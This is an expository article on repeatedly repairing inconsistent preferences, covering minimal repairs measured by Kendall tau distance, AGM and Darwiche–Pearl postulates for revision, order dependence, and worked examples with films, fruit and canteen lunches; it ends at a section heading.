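# Repeated small repairs to inconsistent preferences: whether they settle, and whether their order matters

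## What a minimal repair is, and the three questions about repeating it

To have a preference is to like one thing better than another. Most people hold many preferences, formed at different times and for different reasons, and some of them conflict. One way to cope is to fix each conflict as it shows up, using the smallest change that resolves it. Logicians and computer scientists have studied small repairs of this kind since the 1980s, mostly for beliefs and less often for preferences. Single repairs are fairly well understood, but much less is clear about long sequences in which each repair starts from the result of the last.

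### Rankings, cycles, ties and gaps

Haret and Wallner (2022), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, use the example of a film-streaming service. The service has recorded that a user prefers an arthouse film to a biopic, and the biopic to a comedy. If preferences are transitive, meaning that whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z, then the user also prefers the arthouse film to the comedy. But the user then reports liking the comedy better than the arthouse film. Strict preferences that run in a circle like this form a preference cycle.

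A cycle can't guide the user's choice among the three films, because whichever one they put on, they prefer another. It may also cost them money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She enters a shop with A, swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and leaves with A and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she will always pay for a preferred stamp, whatever has happened before. A collector who remembers the last round might stop paying, so the example is a weaker proof of irrationality than it first appears.

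Even careful comparisons can form a cycle. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Schumm, three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. To the buyer, boxes 1 and 2 differ only in the red ball, which is nicer in box 1. Boxes 2 and 3 differ only in the green ball, which is nicer in box 2, and boxes 3 and 1 differ only in the blue ball, which is nicer in box 3. The buyer therefore sensibly prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. This conflict comes from caring about several things at once, which is one reason to ask how a repair affects each of them.

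When neither of two options is better than the other, there is either a tie, where they are exactly equal, or a preference gap, where they are not. Economists call preferences with such gaps incomplete. Collins, in *Rationality*, points out that someone who is indifferent can settle the matter by flipping a coin, while someone torn between two holidays, or two possible spouses, cannot. A small bonus also distinguishes the two cases. Adding a free night to one of two tied holidays must make it the better one, but if there is a gap, the person may be as torn as before.

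Some gaps can come from not having thought enough, and reflection closes those. Others may be permanent. For example, few people could say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. An ordering with no gaps, where any two items are either ranked or tied, is a ranking with ties, which logicians call a total preorder. Its groups of tied items are called levels.

### The smallest change that will do

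Back to the film user, who now puts the comedy above the arthouse film. The usual recipe is to accept the new judgment, stay consistent, and give up as little as possible of what was there. The old preference for the arthouse film over the comedy has to go. Three strict rankings are then possible:

- comedy, arthouse, biopic, which keeps the old preference for the arthouse film over the biopic;
- biopic, comedy, arthouse, which keeps the old preference for the biopic over the comedy;
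- comedy, biopic, arthouse, which keeps neither.

Haret and Wallner discard the last as too far from the original, because it reverses all three original comparisons while each of the others reverses two. This count of reversed pairs is called the Kendall tau distance. So a minimal repair is a change that removes a conflict while altering as few existing comparisons as possible, and there can be more than one.

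The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same puzzle using brands of mustard. Someone ranks brands A, B, C in that order and comes to like C better than A. The entry lists C, A, B and C, B, A as possible outcomes. But C, B, A reverses all three pairwise preferences, so on a strict count B, C, A should replace it, since that reverses only two. The entry's remedy is to specify, along with the new judgment, which brand moves. If only C moves, the answer is C, A, B.

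Without that information, the agent can pick one of the smallest repairs. Haret and Wallner read such a pick as revealing a preference about preferences, so a user who gives up "biopic over comedy" must have held "arthouse over biopic" more strongly. Their procedure ranks the old comparisons between neighbours by strength. It starts with the new judgment and everything that conflicts with nothing, then adds the old comparisons back, strongest first, skipping any that would close a cycle.

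Alternatively, the agent can keep only what the smallest repairs agree on. For the films, that is "comedy over arthouse", with the biopic not compared to either of the others. This avoids an arbitrary pick but discards a good deal. It also readmits the ranking that was too far away (comedy, biopic, arthouse), because that ranking puts comedy over arthouse too. Haret and Wallner prove that, for any measure of distance that meets four mild conditions, the set of closest rankings cannot always be written as one statement of preference. The output of the repair is then a different kind of thing from the input, which makes it awkward to repair again.

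### AGM, a theory of one step

The recipe comes from the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). The theory grew partly out of earlier work by two of them on changes in legal codes. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. To revise by a new sentence, the agent first removes enough beliefs to avoid contradicting it, then adds it. The theory's postulates require that the revised set contain the new sentence, that it be consistent if the new sentence is, and that the agent drop nothing if the new sentence did not contradict its existing beliefs.

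The postulate for removing as little as possible is Recovery, which requires that if a belief is removed and then added back, every belief lost with it returns. Recovery has been the most disputed part of the theory, and a counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) shows why. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, finds out that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any child. Then a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again in both the son and the daughter, although the novel was the only evidence for them.

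Inconsistency also affects preferences differently. In classical logic, an inconsistent set of this kind contains every sentence, so an agent who has already fallen into contradiction has nothing left to sort out. A preference cycle still has its three comparisons, and dropping one breaks the cycle. The closer match is a belief base, a list of separately held beliefs without all their consequences, from which the agent can remove the more dispensable items until no contradiction is left. Choosing a belief base can also change what counts as a small repair. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that different standards of minimal change may apply to explicit and derived beliefs, and that the outcomes can differ a lot.

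The larger limitation is that AGM covers only one revision. *Belief Revision I* (Huber 2013) illustrates this with Sophia, who expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and who also thinks that weather forecasts are always right. She then learns that the forecast is rain for both days. She has to give up either her belief about Wednesday or her belief about forecasts, and she drops the one about Wednesday because she holds it less firmly. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. Now she must conclude that she misheard the forecast, that forecasts are unreliable, or both. AGM does not determine which, because the first revision used an ordering of how firmly she held her beliefs but produced only new beliefs, with no new ordering to guide the next choice.

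### One ranking, two readings

A ranking with ties shows the gap in AGM. Suppose Sam wonders where a colleague is. He thinks she is most likely at her desk, less likely in the canteen or in a meeting, which are tied, and least likely at home. This ranking has three levels. Sam believes whatever holds on the top level, so he believes she is at her desk. If he learns that she is not, he moves to the most plausible places left and believes she is in the canteen or in a meeting. In 1988 the logician Adam Grove proved that revising in this way, by moving to the most plausible situations in which the new sentence is true, matches the full set of AGM postulates exactly.

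The same ranking can also describe Sam's taste in lunches. Soup is best, salad and a sandwich are equally good, and crisps come last. When the soup sells out, he is content with salad or a sandwich. The mathematics is the same. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *How to Revise a Total Preorder*, note that such orderings represent preferences in many contexts and are also a common tool in belief revision, where they represent plausibility. So a theorem about what happens to a ranking of situations under repeated revision may also apply to preferences.

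Booth and Meyer also state that the one-step postulates fix only the top level of the new ranking. Once Sam has learned that his colleague is not at her desk, "canteen or meeting" must be on top. Below that, the desk can come before home, after it, or level with it, and all three rankings obey AGM. If Sam then hears that she is in neither the canteen nor a meeting, each ranking leads him to a different belief. Rules for repeated revision fill in the rest of the ranking.

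The two readings differ in places. A new belief is a sentence, which divides all situations into those where it is true and those where it is false. A new preference such as "comedy over arthouse" relates two options, and the agent can satisfy it by raising one or lowering the other. For this reason Hansson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) discusses, thinks the priorities that guide belief revision are unsuitable for preferences. *Database Querying under Changing Preferences* similarly contrasts revising a theory by a formula with revising a relation by another relation. The two readings match most closely when the new preference has the form of a sentence, such as "lunches without meat are better", because it then divides the options just as a new belief divides situations.

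Evidence can also show that a belief is false, whereas on a view that goes back to Hume, nothing can show that a basic preference is incorrect. So a theorem about an agent who receives only true information has no direct counterpart for preferences, unless someone can say what would make a new preference correct.

### Three questions about a long run of repairs

If the agent keeps making repairs, does the process settle? It settles, or converges, if further repairs change nothing after some step. Small repairs do not guarantee this, because reversing one comparison can create a cycle with a fourth option that caused no inconsistency before.

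If the process does stop, does it always stop in the same place? It is path dependent when the endpoint varies with the order in which the agent handles conflicts, or with how the agent chooses between equally good repairs. The film user's case is an example of the second kind, because one smallest repair puts the comedy on top and the other puts the biopic there.

The third question is what preferences remain at the end. Suppose an agent responds to every conflict by declaring all options equal. This process settles after one step, gives the same result for every order of conflicts, and leaves the agent indifferent between all options. The repair is far from minimal, but it shows that a process can settle and not depend on order while preserving almost nothing of the agent's original preferences.

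The plural structure of the preferences, meaning their variety, is what survives. It can be measured by the number of gaps and ties, the number of levels, or the number of separate criteria needed to explain the comparisons, and these measures can give different results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alice, who is buying a house and looks at cost, then quality, then neighbourhood, in that order of importance. If each is simply good or bad, there are eight kinds of house and 28 pairs. Alice can be compared with two other buyers. One cares only about cost. The other cares about all three criteria but refuses to trade them off, and so prefers one house to another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on one.

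| Buyer | Gaps | Ties | Levels | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Cost only | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| No trade-offs | 9 | 0 | none, because of the gaps | 3 |

Alice cares about cost, quality and neighbourhood, and she can still compare any two kinds of house. When two houses match on cost and quality, she chooses by neighbourhood. So a complete ranking doesn't show that a buyer has a single simple goal. The table also shows that ties alone are a poor sign of rich values, since the buyer with one goal has the most ties.

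The number of criteria behind a ranking is meaningful only if each criterion can be stated without first consulting the ranking, as cost and neighbourhood can. Otherwise every complete ranking of finitely many options would have exactly one criterion, because a single score can reproduce it. For example, Alice's favourite kind of house could get 8 points, the next 7, and so on down. The count also doesn't measure how much each criterion matters. In Alice's ranking, cost settles 16 of the 28 pairs, quality 8 and neighbourhood 4, so cost already dominates her other two values without having replaced them.

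## Small cases worked by hand: when repairs stop and when order matters

With three or four options, a reader can check every possible repair on paper. One such example can refute a general claim such as "small repairs always settle", but cases this small don't show how often repairs settle in practice.

In the film examples, a is the arthouse film, b the biopic and c the comedy. The string abc means the ranking with a first, b second and c last. A judgment is a new preference the agent adopts, such as "c over a".

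### Why the film case has two answers

The film user starts at abc and then reports "c over a". As the last section showed, cab and bca tie as the smallest repairs, each at Kendall tau distance 2 from abc, while cba is at distance 3.

Haret and Wallner show that no natural measure of distance breaks the tie between cab and bca. They require that the distance be the same in both directions, that renaming the options not change it, that a ranking with fewer reversed pairs count as closer, and that any stretch two rankings share at the top or bottom add nothing. Renaming a as c, b as a, and c as b turns the pair abc and bca into cab and abc. So bca is exactly as far from abc as cab is under any such measure, and cba is further away than either.

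The closest rankings are therefore always cab and bca. No single statement of preference picks out exactly these two, because the only preference they share is "c over a", which also holds in cba.

The theorem does not cover one crude measure, which treats any two different rankings as equally far apart and so fails the condition about fewer reversed pairs. When the new judgment fits the old preferences, an agent who uses this measure keeps both. Otherwise, the agent keeps only the new judgment. Haret and Wallner conjecture that this is the only repair of its kind that always returns one statement.

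Their own solution is the priority among old comparisons described in the last section. If we add a documentary, d, at the bottom, the user starts at abcd and again reports "c over a". The new judgment conflicts only with comparisons among a, b and c, so everything involving d stays, including "c over d". If the user holds "a over b" most firmly, then "b over c", then "c over d", the repair restores "a over b" but leaves out "b over c", which would create a cycle with "c over a" and "a over b". The result is cabd. If the user instead holds "b over c" most firmly, the result is bcad.

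Haret and Wallner prove that a repair rule works from some such priority order exactly when it meets four postulates. The rule must build its result only from the old comparisons and the new judgment. It must change nothing if the new judgment contradicts itself. Its result must not depend on how the judgment is worded. And if the result of one revision already agrees with a further judgment, revising by both judgments together must give that same result.

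This settles a single repair but not a series. The theorem allows each ranking its own priority order and does not link the order before a repair to the order after it. When the user moves from abc to cab, c and a become neighbours for the first time, so "c over a" has no place in the old priorities. The theorem lets the user rank it highest because it is newest, or lowest because it is least tried. An earlier version of the work, *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021), also covers a user who holds "a over b" and "b over c" equally firmly. That user gives up both and is left with "c over a" and no view about b. Haret and Wallner note that it is then unclear whether the user can revise again, because their method has to start from a ranking without gaps.

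### The same judgments in a different order

Now suppose the user breaks the tie toward cab, and two judgments are still to come, "c over a" and "b over a". They are compatible, since bca and cba both satisfy them.

| How the judgments arrive | Route | Final distance from abc |
|---|---|---|
| "c over a", then "b over a" | abc, cab, cba | 3 |
| "b over a", then "c over a" | abc, bac, bca | 2 |
| both together | abc, bca | 2 |

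Each step is a smallest repair. From cab, "b over a" only requires swapping the neighbours a and b, which gives cba. In the other order, both steps swap neighbours and no tie arises. When both judgments arrive together, only bca and cba satisfy them, and bca is closer to abc.

The user who hears "c over a" first ends up reversing every original comparison. At the tie, this user gave up "b over c" to keep "a over b", but the next judgment, "b over a", reversed that too. Had the user chosen bca at the tie, "b over a" would already have been true when it arrived, and all three routes would have ended at bca. So the order of judgments matters here only because of how the user broke the tie, and the user had no reason at the time to break it differently.

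A later judgment can also undo an earlier one that is compatible with it. Starting again from abc, "b over a" gives bac. The next judgment is "c over b", and the rankings closest to bac that satisfy it are cba and acb, which are tied. Choosing acb drops "b over a", which the user has just accepted. If both judgments had arrived together, only cba would have satisfied them.

Taking judgments together seems safer, but it can mean accepting one combined claim or accepting several separate claims at once. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (Chandler and Booth, 2025) discusses a circuit with an adder and a multiplier. Someone comes to believe that both parts work, then learns that the multiplier is broken. If they took in "both work" as a single claim, a standard postulate for repeated revision makes them give up their belief about the adder too. If they took in two separate claims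 at once, it seems they should keep it. The two readings give the same beliefs after the first step and differ only after the second. Preferences raise the same issue. A user who accepts "c over a" and "b over a" together, and later takes back one of them, can keep the other only if the two were stored separately.

### A repair that creates a new conflict

So far the agent has started from a consistent ranking. Now let the agent start with six comparisons among four options that already conflict:

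- a over b, b over c, c over a;
- c over d, d over a, b over d.

They contain three cycles: one through a, b and c, one through a, b and d, and one through a, b, c and d. All three include "a over b". If the agent reverses that preference, b beats everything, c beats d and a, and d beats a. This single reversal removes every cycle and gives the ranking bcda.

But an agent who has noticed only the cycle a, b, c has no reason to reverse "a over b" rather than either of the other two comparisons, since each reversal breaks the cycle and changes only one comparison. Suppose the agent reverses "c over a" instead. Now a beats c, c beats d and d beats a, which is a new cycle, and the cycle a, b, d remains. Reversing "d over a" breaks both cycles and gives the ranking abcd. This agent ends with a in first place, while an agent who reverses "a over b" ends with a in last place, although both started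 from the same comparisons and changed only one at a time.

If the agent instead reverses "b over c", c beats everything, but the cycle a, b, d remains. The agent can break it in three ways, which give cbda, cdab and cabd. That makes five possible endpoints within two reversals, and bcda is the one that changes the original preferences least. An agent could find bcda by counting how many cycles each comparison belongs to, but that requires seeing the whole set of preferences, and an agent who fixes conflicts as they turn up doesn't see the whole set.

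Worse, an agent with no memory of its earlier repairs could alternate between two states forever, even without receiving any new judgment. After reversing "c over a", the agent notices the new cycle a, c, d. One of the smallest ways to break it is to reverse "a over c", which restores the starting point.

### A loop, and two ways to prevent it

New judgments can also keep an agent's ranking from settling. Suppose "c over a", "b over c" and "a over b" arrive repeatedly in that order, and the agent always builds its ranking from the latest two. It starts with the ranking abc, having most recently accepted "a over b".

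1. "C over a" arrives. The agent keeps "a over b", drops "b over c", and moves to cab.
2. "B over c" arrives. The agent keeps "c over a", drops "a over b", and moves to bca.
3. "A over b" arrives. The agent keeps "b over c", drops "c over a", and is back at abc.

Each move reverses two pairs (a Kendall tau distance of 2), which is the smallest change available. Over a full round, the agent reverses each of the three pairs twice and returns to its original ranking.

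Replacing the rule about the latest two judgments with any other rule would not help as long as the agent has to accept every judgment that arrives. No ranking satisfies all three judgments, so in every round at least one of them contradicts the agent's current ranking and forces a change. The three judgments could plausibly keep returning. The buyer of Christmas ornaments in the last section has a good reason for each preference in her cycle, and will reach the same preference whenever she compares two boxes afresh.

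An agent can force repairs to stop by locking every judgment it accepts, along with whatever follows from the locked judgments by transitivity, and refusing any input that contradicts a lock. Unlocked comparisons can still change. The locked comparisons never form a cycle, so some ranking always respects them. Each accepted judgment that isn't already locked locks at least one more pair, and no pair ever loses its lock. Since n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, every pair is locked after at most that many new judgments, and the ranking can't change again. The limit is 3 judgments for three options and 45 for ten.

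In the loop the agent stops sooner. It locks "c over a" and then "b over c", which together imply "b over a", so it refuses "a over b" when that arrives and stays at bca.

The refusal is essential, but it violates AGM's requirement that an agent accept new input. Locking guarantees that the agent settles, but where it settles depends on which judgments come first. If "b over c" and "a over b" arrive before "c over a", the agent ends at abc. If "a over b" and "c over a" arrive before "b over c", it ends at cab.

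An agent can also avoid loops if all its changes point the same way. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, models a person who chooses among the same options several times, each time giving at least as much attention as before to one particular consideration, such as long-run welfare. The key assumption is that any reversal in the person's preference between two options favours the one that does better on that consideration. If the consideration ranks all the options without ties, a pair that has reversed once can never reverse back. Ertemel also assumes that the person initially never prefers an option that is worse all round. Then, on any fixed menu, the person never returns to an abandoned option, so a menu of m options allows at most m − 1 changes of choice. The loop above breaks the key assumption because it reverses each pair first one way and then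 the other.

When the consideration ranks all the options without ties, Ertemel also measures how far the person has moved, using the Kendall tau distance between the old and new rankings. This is the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring options that turns one ranking into the other. Under the assumption, every swap on a shortest route moves the person closer to the ranking given by the emphasised consideration. If that ranking is cba and the person starts at abc, they can make at most three swaps. They may stop earlier, so their final ranking need not match the consideration's. The direction of movement is an assumption about the agent and doesn't follow from the idea of a smallest repair, as the film user's loop shows.

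Locking and a fixed direction work for the same reason. Each repair lowers a count, which is the number of unlocked pairs under locking and the number of pairs that still disagree with the emphasised ranking under a fixed direction. A count can't fall below zero, so the process must stop.

### When every route leads to the same place

Ideally, repairs would stop and would reach the same result in any order. In 1942, the mathematician Max Newman proved when a process that always stops also has only one possible endpoint from a given starting point.

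A fork is a state from which the agent could take either of two next steps. The fork can be rejoined if the agent can eventually reach the same state whichever step it takes. A process that always stops has a unique endpoint from every starting state exactly when every fork can be rejoined (Newman's lemma).

One direction is easy, since if there is only one endpoint, all the branches meet there. Apt's *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* reproduces a short proof of the other direction. A state is ambiguous if it can lead to two different endpoints, E and F. If the first steps toward E and F lead to the same state, that state is also ambiguous. If they lead to different states, this is a fork, so the two branches can rejoin at some state, from which the agent eventually reaches an endpoint G. G can't be the same as both E and F. If it differs from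 E, the state after the step toward E can lead to both E and G, so it is ambiguous too. The same argument works for F if G differs from F. Every ambiguous state can therefore lead to another ambiguous state in one step, so the process could run forever if it started from one. But the process always stops, so there are no ambiguous states.

Without the requirement that the process always stops, there can be more than one endpoint even if every fork can be rejoined. Suppose an agent can move back and forth between two states, X and Y, and each state also has an exit to its own endpoint. Every fork can be rejoined, because an agent who has moved from X to Y can go back and take X's exit, but the process can still end in two different places.

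With the lemma, we can tell whether order matters by checking single forks, rather than all 3,628,800 orders in which, say, ten judgments can arrive. Apt applies the lemma to games in which players discard strictly dominated strategies, meaning that some other strategy does better whatever the opponents do. In a finite game the discarding always stops, and discarding one dominated strategy leaves the others dominated, so forks can be rejoined and all orders lead to the same reduced game. With other kinds of dominance, discarding one strategy can remove the reason for discarding another, and Apt notes that order usually matters then.

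Preference repairs tend to resemble those other kinds. In the four-option example, if the agent can reverse each pair at most once, it must stop within six reversals. If it first reverses "a over b", it reaches the ranking bcda and has nothing left to repair. If it first reverses "b over c", it can never reach bcda, because that ranking includes "b over c" and the agent can't reverse the pair again. The order of repairs therefore affects where the agent ends up.

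For the film user with two judgments on the way, a state has to include the judgments that are still waiting. From abc, the user can go to cab with "b over a" waiting, or to bac with "c over a" waiting. The first can then lead only to cba, and the second only to bca. A fixed rule for breaking ties leaves one possible repair for each judgment, but the final ranking still depends on which judgment arrives first.

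### Giving up a preference without adopting its opposite

Removing a preference is simpler than reversing one, and repeated removal always stops because each step leaves fewer preferences. In *Efficient minimal preference change* (2015), Alechina, Liu and Logan work out how much computation it takes to make the smallest removal, which they call minimal contraction. Their agents may leave some pairs of options unranked, but any preference that follows from others by transitivity counts as theirs too.

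That last condition makes removal harder than it sounds. Suppose an agent wants to stop preferring x to y, and z lies between them. If "x over z" and "z over y" both remain, "x over y" comes back by transitivity. The agent has to cut one of these two links, and has to do so for every option between x and y. The links for different options in between are all different. So the cost of dropping "x over y" is

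number of options between x and y, plus 1,

where the 1 is for "x over y" itself.

Alechina and colleagues give the example of a person who ranks apples over pears over oranges over bananas, which makes six pairwise preferences. She learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and comes to prefer bananas. To accept this she must first drop "apple over banana". Pears and oranges lie in between, so she must also drop one preference for each of them, making three in total. Alechina and colleagues name two ways to do this. She can drop her preferences for pears and oranges over bananas, or her preferences for apples over pears and oranges. *Contracting preference relations for database applications* (Mindolin and Chomicki, 2009) includes a third way among the possibilities it lists for any ranking of four items.

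| Dropped along with "apple over banana" | Ranking once she adds "banana over apple" |
|---|---|
| pear over banana, orange over banana | banana, apple, pear, orange |
| apple over pear, apple over orange | pear, orange, banana, apple |
| apple over pear, orange over banana | pear, banana, apple, orange |

All three final rankings lie at Kendall tau distance 3 from the original. Each puts banana and apple side by side, and they differ only in where that pair sits among the fruits that used to lie between them. The same pattern holds for any ranking without ties or gaps. When an agent reverses two options with k others between them, there are exactly k + 1 smallest repairs. The film case, with only the biopic in between, has two, and reversing the top and bottom of a list of ten has nine. The further apart the two options were, the more smallest repairs there are, and the choice among them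 is arbitrary.

Mindolin and Chomicki use a weaker standard of minimality, under which a contraction is minimal if dropping only part of it would not have been enough. This admits a fourth repair for the fruit, in which the person gives up "apple over banana", "apple over orange", "pear over banana" and "pear over orange", and keeps "apple over pear" and "orange over banana". One of the ways they offer to avoid an arbitrary choice is to drop every preference that any minimal repair would drop. With four items in a row, that removes all six preferences, even though the person wanted to give up only one.

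The user can also protect chosen preferences from removal. If the fruit buyer protects "apple over pear" and "pear over orange", only one of the four repairs is left, and she ends up with the ranking banana, apple, pear, orange. The result is unique here because she has told the procedure more about what she values.

Even with three films, the result of a sequence of removals can depend on order and on tie-breaking. Alechina and colleagues give an algorithm that drops a single preference in time proportional to the number of options. It breaks ties by always cutting links to the less preferred of the two options. Suppose someone ranks films a, b and c in that order, then drops "a over c" followed by "a over b". To drop "a over c", the algorithm also cuts "b over c", so dropping "a over b" leaves no preferences. If the person had cut "a over b" in the first step instead, they would have removed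 the same number of preferences in that step, the second request would have needed no change, and "b over c" would have survived. Dropping "a over b" first and "a over c" second also saves "b over c". Alechina and colleagues point out that the choice of links is harmless for one removal, but for a sequence the agent has to look ahead.

They argue that order makes no difference when the preferences to be dropped fall into groups that share no options, with the options in each group forming a single line. This condition is too weak. Take the ranking w, x, y, z, and drop "x over z" and "w over y", which have no option in common. If the algorithm drops "x over z" first, it also cuts "y over z", and then dropping "w over y" also cuts "x over y", for a total of four removals. If it drops "w over y" first, it also cuts "x over y". Now y no longer lies between x and z, so dropping "x over z" requires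 no further cuts, and the total is three. Order matters here because "x over y" lies on the path of both requests. It stops mattering under a stricter condition, that no preference the agent might cut for one request is among those it might cut for the other. In a ranking of six options, abcdef, dropping "a over c" and "d over f" meets this condition.

When requests overlap, the best plan is to consider them all at once and look for the smallest total removal. Alechina and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard. A method that solved it quickly in every case would also solve a huge family of other problems quickly, and whether such a method exists is the open question of P versus NP. Their proof uses only ties. It starts from multicut, the task of separating listed pairs of points in a network by cutting as few links as possible, which is known to be NP-hard even when every point is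 linked to every other. If each point is an option and each link is a tie, two options remain tied by transitivity exactly when a path of links still connects them, so separating the listed pairs is the same task as dropping the listed ties.

The result concerns the worst case, and for four options the search is trivial. But it gives an agent with many entangled preferences a practical reason to repair them one at a time, and the outcome of repairs made that way depends on their order.

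## Postulates for repeated revision, and what they leave open

In the last section, an agent who made the smallest repair each time could end up with different preferences depending on the order of its judgments, partly because no rule connected one repair to the next. Logicians studying belief revision faced the same problem in the 1990s and proposed postulates about what each revision must preserve for later ones. In their work, beliefs are revised by sentences, so the results carry over most directly to a person who adopts a general preference, such as "lunches without meat are better".

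### What the one-step postulates allow

Suppose Sam ranks four canteen lunches, best first: a ham sandwich (w1), a salad (w2), chicken soup (w3) and lentil soup (w4). He then comes to think that meat-free lunches (w2 and w4) are better. Call this input A. The AGM postulates require the salad, the best meat-free lunch, to come first, but they allow the other three to follow in any of 13 orders, counting ties. Several of these orders rank the chicken soup above the ham sandwich, although A gives Sam no reason to change how he ranks two lunches that both contain meat.

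Even the wording of an input can matter. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, imagine an agent who believes only that p or q is true. One copy of the agent hears "p" and another hears the equivalent "not not p". Both must now believe p, but if they then learn that p is false, the postulates allow the first to believe q and the second to believe not-q. Booth and Meyer therefore require that equivalent inputs produce the same ranking, as well as the same beliefs.

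The extreme case is amnesic revision, in which an agent who meets a contradiction keeps the new input and forgets everything else. Jin and Thielscher point out in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (2006) that it satisfies every AGM postulate. The film user would revise this way under the crude measure that treats all different rankings as equally far apart.

### Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates

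In 1997 the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates. Their 1994 version had conflicted with AGM, and they removed the conflict by letting revision act on an agent's whole state, so two agents with the same beliefs can have different rankings and respond differently to the same news.

S is the agent's state, Bel(S) is the set of beliefs that hold throughout its top level, and S∗A is the state after the agent accepts A. Given the one-step postulates, each postulate for repeated revision is equivalent to a condition on the ranking.

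| | Postulate | Condition on the ranking after A |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If B implies A, then Bel(S∗A∗B) = Bel(S∗B) | Items that fit A keep their order among themselves |
| C2 | If B contradicts A, then Bel(S∗A∗B) = Bel(S∗B) | Items that don't fit A keep their order among themselves |
| C3 | If Bel(S∗B) contains A, so does Bel(S∗A∗B) | An item that fits A and was strictly above one that doesn't stays strictly above it |
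| C4 | If Bel(S∗B) doesn't contain not-A, neither does Bel(S∗A∗B) | An item that fits A and was at least level with one that doesn't stays at least level with it |

C1 covers a general input followed by a more specific one. If Sam comes to prefer meat-free lunches and then, more narrowly, lentil dishes, his favourite must be the same as if he had adopted only the second preference. The first change must therefore leave the salad above the lentil soup in his ranking. C2 covers an input followed by its opposite. If Sam switches to meat-free lunches and later back to meat, his favourite meat lunch must be the one he had before, so the first change must also leave the ham sandwich above the chicken soup.

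C3 and C4 prevent an input from lowering the options it favors relative to the others. Sam already ranked the salad above the chicken soup, so a new liking for meat-free food can't reverse that ranking. If the two had been level, the salad couldn't have fallen below the soup.

After A, the salad comes first and the ham sandwich stays above the chicken soup. Only the lentil soup can still move. It can go above both meat lunches, between them, below both, or level with either, so 5 of the 13 orders remain.

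Jin and Thielscher show that amnesic revision satisfies C1, C3 and C4 but fails C2, so of the four postulates only C2 stops the agent from forgetting everything. C2 is also the most disputed. Critics use the circuit example from the last section, where C2 forces someone who learns that the multiplier is broken to give up a belief about the adder too. Jin and Thielscher defend C2 by comparing it with C1, which almost everyone accepts. If news about A gives no reason to reorder the items that fit A, they see no reason why it should reorder the others.

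C1 and C2 are also open to doubt when applied to preferences. Revision is meant for an agent who learns more about a fixed situation, while belief update is meant for a situation that has itself changed. Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* that the counterparts of C1 and C2 are each inconsistent with the standard postulates for update, while an update rule can satisfy C3 and C4. Revision seems the right model if Sam is finding out what he liked all along, but if his tastes have changed, update may fit better, and there is then less reason to accept C1 and C2.

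In *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision*, Booth and Chandler reduce the four postulates to a single statement about an agent that accepts A and then B. If the agent still believes A afterwards, its beliefs are the same as if it had accepted "A and B" as one input. If it now rejects A, its beliefs are the same as if it had accepted only B. If it is undecided about A, its beliefs are the ones that those two sets share. The only thing the postulates leave open about the second step is therefore whether the agent still believes A, rejects it or is undecided.

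### Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision

Three rules fill in the whole ranking.

Natural revision moves the highest-ranked items that fit the input to the top and keeps everything else in the same order. This changes the ranking as little as the postulates allow. According to *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn considered this rule and rejected it, and Craig Boutilier later reintroduced it independently.

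Lexicographic revision ranks every item that fits the input above every item that doesn't, and keeps the old order within each group. It changes the ranking as much as the postulates allow. The idea also goes back to Spohn, and Abhaya Nayak developed it in the 1990s.

In Booth and Meyer's restrained revision, the agent first breaks each tie between an item that fits the input and one that doesn't by ranking the fitting item just above the other. The agent then applies natural revision.

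Suppose Sam also comes to prefer hot lunches (input B). Both w3 and w4 are hot, but only w4, the lentil soup, is also meat-free. Each column gives the ranking, best first, after the inputs named at the top have arrived.

| Rule | A | A, then B | B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | w2 w4 w1 w3 | w4 w3 w2 w1 | w3 w4 w1 w2 | w4 w2 w3 w1 |
| Natural | w2 w1 w3 w4 | w3 w2 w1 w4 | w3 w1 w2 w4 | w2 w3 w1 w4 |
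| Restrained | w2 w1 w3 w4 | w3 w2 w1 w4 | w3 w1 w2 w4 | w2 w3 w1 w4 |

Under lexicographic revision, Sam chooses the lentil soup whichever preference came first, but the order still decides whether the salad or the chicken soup comes second. Under natural revision, he ends with the chicken soup if his preference for hot food came last, and with the salad if his preference for meat-free food did. The lentil soup stays at the bottom, although it is the only lunch that meets both of his new preferences, and repeating the two inputs only makes the salad and the chicken soup trade places. Restrained revision gives the same results as natural revision because the ranking has no ties to split.

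Natural revision preserves more of the old ranking than lexicographic revision does. With A first, it reverses three of the six original comparisons, while lexicographic revision reverses all six. With B first, natural revision reverses two and lexicographic revision reverses five. But Sam finds the lunch that suits both preferences only under lexicographic revision.

*Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* (2019) proves that these three rules are the only ones that satisfy the four postulates and three further conditions. Under these conditions, apart from the items that go to the top, the new order of any two items may depend only on how the old ranking placed those two and whether each fits the input. The names of the items must also make no difference. The conditions rule out, for example, salad, ham sandwich, lentil soup, chicken soup as the order after A, because the lentil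 soup overtakes one meat lunch but not the other, although both were above it before and A treats them alike.

### When the order of inputs makes no difference to the top

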